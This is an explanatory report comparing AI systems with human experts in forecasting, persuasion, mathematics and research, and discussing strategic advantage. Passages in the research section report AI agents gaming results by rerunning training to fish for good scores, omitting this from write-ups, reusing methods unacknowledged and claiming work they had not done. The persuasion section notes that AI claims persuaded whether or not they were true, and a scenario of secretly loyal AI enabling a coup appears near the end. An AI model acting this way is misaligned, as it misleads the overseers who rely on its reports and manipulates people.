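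Its best outside evidence is a Financial Times test of forecasts of interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. An AI system was about as accurate as the market, and it cited market prices as a main source in its written explanations. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for instance, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s.

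That example is weak evidence. Forecasting 100% when the market was at 92% improved the Brier score by 0.0064, but would have worsened it by about 0.15 if the forecast had been wrong. If the market's 92% was accurate, 100% was a slightly bad forecast that happened to be right. A long record of such decisions would be much more persuasive.

### Can anyone beat the market price?

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price with each market question, so the AI systems might mostly be copying it. The institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 423,396 market forecasts to see which forecasters had improved on the price.

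Of 527 forecasters, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was reliably better after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because some of 527 forecasters will look good by luck. Before that correction, two looked significantly better, Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the roughly 90 forecasters who might have been no different from the market.

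The superforecasters' squared error on their 57 resolved market questions was 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market. Cassi's lead over the market was slightly larger, at 0.022 against 0.017. Dominus argues that these two results should be tested separately, without the correction, because other people had singled out both competitors weeks earlier. Both results are then statistically significant, with p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, whose system the institute singled out because it had scored so well, presumably on many of the same questions.

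The test is also harder than it sounds. The price in the prompt is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, but the scoring uses the newer, more accurate price (a squared error of 0.077 instead of 0.084). A system that relies on its prompt therefore starts slightly behind, though one that can search the web might find the newer price.

The institute ran some models both with and without the price. Without it, they typically scored 51.5 on the index, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. With it, they reached 68.1, but repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average they made the forecast worse when they departed from the crowd. These models lacked the research process that Cassi and others add. The leaders did better than copying the price would have, the superforecasters by 4.7 points and Cassi by 5.7.

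Superforecasters used the prices too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". A market price combines the views of many people who have money at stake, and probably those of some bots. If neither the best people nor the best AI systems can clearly improve on it, one explanation is that these questions left little room for improvement, since about half of them had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Another is that 57 questions are far too few to detect a modest improvement.

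### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs a fairer contest, where people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. For the human team, it picks ten professional forecasters with excellent records on its site. Anyone can enter a bot, and the ten that do best on a separate set of questions form the bot team. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

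In the spring 2026 tournament, the professionals and the bots had 99 scored questions in common. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the human forecasts.

The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the outcome that happened:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the bots and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave a 70% probability to what happened and the bots gave 60%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. The last column of the table shows the probability the bots would have needed to give to get each season's average score if the professionals gave 70%.

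| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% range | Equivalent to a professional 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 69.8% |

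The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons, then nearly caught up by the fifth. When Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the Metaculus professionals had won every time "by a large margin", the spring results were not yet out. The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, so it is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between questions. (The range in the last row follows from that p-value.)

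People still do better than bots in the individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Bots gained more than people from working as a team in these tournaments, perhaps because a single bot is more likely to make a serious mistake that the others don't share.

In Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, the professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots won, they won by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions that ask for a number, such as a petrol price, and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. These groups are small, and only nine questions were multiple-choice.

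### Bigger teams of bots did worse

The best bot in the spring tournament scored −4.5 on its own against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding more than ten bots made the forecast worse. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which is like forecasting 62% when the professionals forecast 70%.

The averaging formula predicts that extra copies soon stop helping when they make the same mistakes, but not that they do harm. It assumes that every member is equally good, but here each new member was weaker than the ones before. The bots probably also share many errors, because they use only a few underlying models. The ten best-placed outside bot makers who answered a spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecast.

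Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more won in every pair. With GPT-5.1, for example, it scored 11.3 against the other in-house bots, compared with 4.6 for the standard version. Extra reasoning therefore improves forecasts even though the model can't check its answer, at least in the amounts Metaculus tried.

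### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to everybody, including bots, and has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, while the summer Cup was still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588 and two more bots with 557 and 533. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places. About a month earlier, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at 15%.

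Luck plays a large part in results over fifty questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, so finishing first isn't good evidence that a bot is the best forecaster. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cup to an exhibition match.

Weaker bots also look better than they are in the full table, because it includes many people who answered only a few questions. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd in the spring Cup, ahead of about 97% of more than a thousand entrants. But *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that only 54 of them answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd in that group, which put it in the bottom half.

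### How a bot no better than people can make a fortune

Preseen also built the Kalshi bot that, the company's founder told Astral Codex Ten, turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. This result may not be typical, because people whose bots lose money are less likely to talk about them. If the story is true, the bot multiplied its money about 57,000 times with forecasts about as accurate as those of the best people.

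The number of bets explains this growth. A person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to decide how much to stake, while the AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. If it made 100 bets a week for 30 weeks, one after another, it would need to gain an average of only 0.37% of its funds per bet to grow them 57,000-fold. A person with the same skill who made three bets a week would have turned $35 into about $49 in that time.

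Such growth depends on a supply of mispriced bets, which ran out. Another seven months at the same rate would have produced over $100 billion, but each market can absorb only a few thousand dollars before its price corrects. The founder said similar AIs had also begun to compete for the remaining bets. The gain came from speed and reach, and partly from being first.

Speed also makes forecasts cheap. A system from FutureSearch, another forecasting company, took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that respiratory infections such as colds would fall by half in the United States by 2040. It listed 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's AI estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated between 5% and 10%. A team of superforecasters might take weeks over a question like this and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

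De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who doubted in 2025 that language models could compete, now thinks that hard-to-define judgement matters less than it seemed. People often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do the analysis, and in half an hour it does work that would take de Neufville a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. If de Neufville is right, speed and breadth can replace some of what looks like deeper thinking in human experts.

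### Levelling off or going past?

From the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026, the Metaculus bots gained nearly 19 points on the professionals, or about two a month. By the summer the two groups were level, whereas at that pace the bots would have led by about seven points. A lead that large is just outside the range consistent with the summer result. This is weak evidence that the bots slowed down as they reached the level of the best humans, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

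There are other explanations. The earlier seasons showed no steady trend, so the rate of two points a month comes from a single jump. The professionals may also be improving, because top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. If both sides use the same models, the gap between them could stay near zero while both improve. Comparing new AI systems with people who forecast without AI would show whether this is happening, but such people are becoming hard to find.

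Astral Codex Ten expects the bots to keep improving. In July 2026 it put the best bots at about 31 on another Metaculus scale, gaining 0.9 points a month, and top professionals at 36. On that trend, the bots would match the professionals around the end of the year and lead by about six points the following July. It expects to have a fairly good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

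Whether that is long enough depends on the size of the lead. Scores in the spring tournament had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. Detecting a true lead of five points, with an 80% chance of a significant result, would take about 100 questions, or one season. A two-point lead would take about 640 questions, or two years at three tournaments a year, and a one-point lead would take more than eight years. The summer result was less precise than the spring one, so detection may take even longer.

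A two-point lead is the difference between saying 70% and saying 71.4%. A bot with that lead could make a lot of money over thousands of bets, yet the tournaments might take until 2028 to confirm that it was better than people. There are enough questions, since ForecastBench alone has tested AI systems on thousands, but too few human forecasts. If AI forecasters become much better than people, one or two seasons should be enough to show it.

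De Neufville thinks AI forecasters still have room to improve, because some of their faults look easy to fix. For example, they can't always read web pages that people can. They are also sometimes too sure of their reasoning, or miss a connection that other forecasters would make, and those problems may take longer to fix.

### What the tournaments leave out

Most tournament questions ask whether something will happen within a few months, but somebody choosing a policy needs to know what will happen if they adopt it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to think the systems have improved since but are still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions.

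Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that the economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. That may be because a bad economy helps the opposition party and then continues, in which case the Democrats' victory did no harm. A forecaster can try to separate causation from correlation by estimating the probability of every combination of the relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to estimate but takes an AI little computing. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has published a test of how well it works.

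History happens only once, so researchers can't check what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Its researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay the game from there many times to measure the effect. A game is simpler than the real world, but the experiments could show how much less accurate an AI is on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

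Long-range forecasts have the opposite problem, as the answer exists but arrives too late to be useful. Nobody can score the forecasts about colds until 2040, and the agreement between two AIs and a superforecaster proves little if all three relied on the same research. Forecasts of rare events are also hard to test. FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and Preseen's gave 2.2%. If no treaty appears, their squared errors will be 0.0001 and 0.0005, which are almost the same even though one estimate is more than double the other. Tournaments hardly measure such differences, which matter a great deal to a government planning for wars or pandemics.

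Forecasters have also done badly on AI itself. AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports having given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that it would happen that year.

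Nearly all the misses underestimated AI progress. That pattern is stronger evidence than a single surprise, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Todd, whose forecasts were higher than most, expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Of the groups Todd compares, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

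These misses aren't independent. If AI improves faster than people expect, most forecasts about it will be too low, so a long list of misses may reflect one large mistake. Some of the experts Alexander interviewed doubt that the field is an exception. But when human and AI forecasters share such an error, neither can correct the other, and more copies of the AI would repeat it.

Extending the recent trend worked better in at least one case. Bastani and colleagues expected AI to match superforecasters on ForecastBench's data questions in June 2026 and on its market questions in August. AI matched them on the data questions in May and on the market questions at the end of June.

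## How far past the experts is AI in persuasion, mathematics and research?

In forecasting, where feedback is slow and noisy, AI roughly matches the best people. Persuasion, mathematics and research are useful comparisons because their results differ in how easy they are to check. A computer can check a formal proof line by line. A questionnaire after a conversation can show whether it changed someone's mind. A research paper can take an expert days to judge, and another expert may still disagree.

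### Debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI who argued for it, then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. They measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

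The researchers sought out strong human opponents. They held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept the best 87. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international event. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

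After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
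| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. The best of them, a coached debater, moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, against 13.9 for AI in the same experiments.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

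### How much of the lead is skill?

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. So in the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a slowed-down AI, which wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending it. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% range from −1.7 to 1.6.

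Volume and speed therefore seem to explain all of AI's lead over the best-prepared people, since message for message it argued about as well as a coached debate champion. They seem to explain less than half of its 8-point lead over ordinary people. When slowed to human pace, the AI still moved opinion by about 9.7 points, 5 more than ordinary people did.

The extra volume probably helped because it contained more checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, the slowed-down AI about 12, and the coached debaters only four or five, even though coaching had raised their number by half. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

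The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the claims were false. Making many claims takes breadth and speed but no deep understanding of the listener. The debaters were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI with less than half as many claims, so they must have been doing something else well.

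The tie might not hold under other conditions. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, which suits long messages, so a system trained to write short ones might do better. People might also do better if the chat program had not stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply.

Much of the AI's advantage should disappear in spoken conversation. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and people usually speak about four times as fast. An AI also couldn't talk much faster than its listener could follow.

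### Are people near the limit of persuasion?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because people were already close to the limit. The experiments show that trained people were not close to it in typed conversations with strangers, since even coached champions fell at least four points short of what was possible. But the experiments do not quite test the prediction, because changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's interests, and giving away part of a £1 bonus barely is.

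A narrower claim could still be true, that nobody who types at human speed can do much better than a coached debater. The tie with the slowed-down AI is only weak evidence for this, because two equal players can both fall far short of the best possible performance, as the best awari programs did.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

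In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The 21 is not comparable with the 13 in the British experiments, which used different issues and people. But the twentyfold difference within this study is far larger than the difference between AI and any group of people in the table.

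How much attention the listener gives the subject may therefore matter more than who is arguing. AI has a clear lead when someone spends fifteen minutes discussing a policy. When the user is focused on something else, any persuader, human or AI, may have little effect. However, the study covered only one policy, and there may have been few chances to raise the hidden arguments.

Most political persuasion does not involve long conversations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But an advertisement can reach millions of people who would never agree to chat with a campaign's bot, so a campaign could not simply replace its advertisements with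 chatbots.

### What Alpöge and Claude each supplied

In mathematics, AI has helped settle questions that had defeated every expert who tried them. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859, one of the most famous open problems, remains unproved. Mathematicians have a formula for roughly how many prime numbers lie below any given number, and the hypothesis puts a tight bound on how far the true count can stray from it.

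On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files and checking them with two independent programs, which found no errors. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis.

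Alpöge supplied much of the direction. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier setting, then steered the work towards one where two ideas might fit together. Claude made a key suggestion in the later stages, and Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, stresses that the collaboration took months and that Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician. Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone. That seems plausible, but nobody has reported testing it.

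People also steered the Navier–Stokes run by dividing up the problem and passing ideas between groups of agents. Both proofs therefore show that a person or small team with AI can outperform the whole profession working without it. They are weaker evidence that AI is better than a leading mathematician at choosing what to try.

AI's successes could also mislead, because there are thousands of open problems and people hear about the ones that happen to suit AI. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who points out that for decades before the proof, people had named it as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

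### New ideas or very long chains of old ones?

The 17-million-line proof is too long for anyone to write or read, but its length is a poor measure of how much reasoning the theorem requires. A version with 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, appeared on 25 November and also passed the checks.

Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with the help of several AI models. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the hypothesis from two estimates that follow from published theorems and one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. The draft does not yet prove this inequality, but reduces it to thirteen simpler statements and relies on the Lean code for part of the argument.

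The proof therefore uses a lot of known mathematics, and anything new is probably in the inequality or the construction behind it. It can still be original, since famous human proofs also consist largely of known results, arranged in a way nobody had thought of.

It is too early to say how deep the new part is. Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Terence Tao had already argued that mathematicians should give more credit for digesting proofs, including finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

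In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof has to give people insight. This is mostly a disagreement about what "proof" should mean, since the hypothesis is true either way. Still, a large part of a mathematician's job is explaining why a theorem holds, and Claude's 17 million lines did not explain why this one does.

Two weeks after the Riemann proof, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any space that can be stretched into a four-dimensional sphere without tearing can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), six papers dated 4 December construct "exotic" spheres that can't be smoothly matched to the ordinary one, and a Lean proof confirms the main result.

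One exotic sphere is enough to refute the conjecture, and mathematicians had been proposing candidates for decades. The hard part was proving that one of them has no smooth match. Brute-force search can't prove that, because failing to find a match, however many are tried, doesn't show that none exists.

AI has not solved every problem whose answer a computer could check. P versus NP, one of the central open questions, asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*, and specialists disagree about whether an answer is near. Scott Aaronson wrote in November that he felt for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ was not far away. Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), does not expect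 to live to see one from a human or a machine. Both had seen the same run of AI results, so experts evidently cannot tell from those results where AI's reach in mathematics ends.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could make a discovery in AI research. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access.

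The benchmark was a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced it because ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model only one score per attempt, which doesn't show which step went wrong. The new method also uses error messages and other comments on failed attempts, and the model acts as its own teacher.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we generously ignore how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. In the full report (Owen, 2026), Fable 5 achieved 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

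Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5's notes describe its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention its repeats.

Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper still didn't fully match its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments.

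The test sets a very high standard because Epoch picked one human method that had succeeded. Most researchers who used 3,000 hours of computing on an original idea would also fail to match it. A fairer comparison would give several good researchers the same task and budget. Another reason to discount Fable 5's score is that Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

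### Repeating the work behind two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked them to write their own paper on each. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

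The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors. But those authors gave the finished papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents gave up on good ideas too early. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected all of them within 14 hours and then argued that no such method could work, with 110 hours left. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

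Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own approaches, which could have made them harsher. The graders also had months to do the work, while the agents had days. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The team published the reviews and most of the logs, and repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways.

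A larger test in the natural sciences had a similar outcome. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, for a total of 15 follow-up projects to their own papers and for the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 projects, and none of the 135 resulting papers met every condition. The researchers judged 114 of the papers untrustworthy, most often because they claimed work the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

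A paper failed if it did not meet every condition, a rule that would probably reject some sound human work as well. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the AI models being tested. But the high rate of false claims is a more basic failure than falling short of a demanding standard.

### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Fable 5's results do show a gap. It gained almost nothing in Epoch's research test, but it answered 88% of the questions in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier earlier in 2026.

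Whether the gap is growing is much less clear, because showing that would take at least two measurements of open-ended work, some time apart, and most of these tests have been run only once. Open-ended work shows signs of improvement too. In the test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 6 trustworthy papers out of 15 and the newer GPT-6 Astra produced 11, though GPT-6 Astra was grading its own work. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have. Even so, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for an employee when doing Epoch's own work.

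The distinction between checkable and open-ended tasks also explains less than it seems to. AI is ahead of the experts in persuasion, even though nobody can verify in advance which argument will win someone over. Epoch's research task had a clear score, but the models did badly on it. That task was hard because each check required an expensive training run and the models had to decide for themselves what was worth trying. In persuasion, the experimenters had already chosen the topic and a strategy that earlier studies had found effective, and each conversation took only minutes.

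Choosing a direction may therefore matter as much as being able to check the answer. Alpöge made many of those choices for the Riemann proof, which is one reason to expect AI working alone to be less far ahead in mathematics than the theorems suggest. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agree that progress will be fast where success is easy to measure, such as making existing systems more efficient, but do not think this will lead to explosive progress in general. The research tests favour their view for the models of mid-2026, but cannot show how long the weakness will last.

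### What would count as deeper cognition?

The size of an improvement doesn't show whether it came from a new idea, as two examples in *An apple picking model for AI R&D* illustrate. In January 2026, an AI system made a piece of code used in the protein program AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". In 2024, people competing to train a small language model as fast as possible invented Muon, a new way to adjust a network's parameters, and cut the training time by 21%. The gains are similar, but only Muon was a new idea, and companies have since used it to train much larger models.

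A better test is to remove the AI's advantages in speed and volume and measure how much of its lead remains. When Hackenburg and colleagues did this for persuasion, the AI's lead over the best people vanished. The equivalent in mathematics would be to run many more copies of an older model, for much longer, on a theorem that a newer model has proved. If the older model still failed, the newer model's success would have to come from something other than more copies or more time.

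The history of the Riemann hypothesis is a rough version of that test. Mathematicians worked on it for 167 years, while Alpöge and Claude needed months, so more human time was evidently a poor substitute for whatever the pair had. This is the best evidence of deeper cognition in any of the three fields, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from Claude's insight rather than Alpöge's, or from the stamina to carry a very long argument through without a mistake.

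Later use of the proof should help settle this. Go professionals adopted AlphaGo's openings because the moves worked in their own games. If number theorists can use the main inequality to prove other theorems, Alpöge and Claude will have found an idea of lasting value as well as a proof.

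## Could a country or company with such systems gain a decisive strategic advantage?

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as having enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination". That is a much higher standard than being ahead. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not subdue the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own.

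A large economic lead may not bring control either. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) distinguishes a first-mover advantage, a temporary head start, from a decisive economic advantage, which keeps growing because the leader reinvests its gains faster than the follower can catch up. But Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea, yet can hardly coerce it on anything it cares about.

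North Korea can resist much stronger states because it has nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore separates two levels of superiority. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its rivals in most contests while their nuclear weapons still protected them from conquest. A "strategic monopoly" would overcome those weapons too. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. Its holder would also have to govern what it won, which can be hard even with overwhelming technological superiority. The United States had that superiority over the Taliban for two decades and still lost.

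A company could afford the research. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, puts private AI investment in the United States at over $100 billion in 2024. The US Defense Department's budget for research and testing was about $140 billion in 2025. But a company has no army, and a government could seize its data centres, so the company would probably have to work through a government or take one over. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon cites a scenario in which the head of an AI project makes the systems that control drones and robots secretly loyal to one person. Such a coup would give that person control of one country, which would still face the same foreign rivals.

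### What a lead of decades did in 1991

Arguments that modest superiority is enough often start with the Gulf War, as former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's does in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

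Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust. The Iraqis could understand all of this technology, so an AI system would not need to invent anything unimaginable to give its owner a similar advantage.

Besides better technology, the coalition had better-trained crews, and it bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war. It was also fighting for a limited goal, the liberation of Kuwait, against a country without nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The war is good evidence that a technological lead of a few decades can decide a battle, but it provides little evidence about whether such a lead can bring domination.

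### How much faster would research have to be?

Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated scientists would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. That forecast assumes an intelligence explosion. Without one, the advantage would depend on how much people could speed up weapons research with the AI systems they had built.

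If the leader's research runs s times as fast as its rival's for t years, the leader gains

(s − 1) × t years

of progress at the rival's pace. A lead of 25 years would take 25 years at double speed, just over six years at five times the speed, and 2.8 years at ten times. Pruet and colleagues use a tenfold speed-up to illustrate the danger to submarines. If AI sped up undersea sensing that much from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment.

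A tenfold speed-up is a demanding assumption. By Amdahl's formula, it's possible only if experiments and other work that AI can't speed up make up less than a tenth of the original research time. If they make up a quarter, research can't go more than four times as fast, and gaining a 25-year lead takes over eight years. Fewer and better-chosen experiments would help, but new missiles would still need flight tests.

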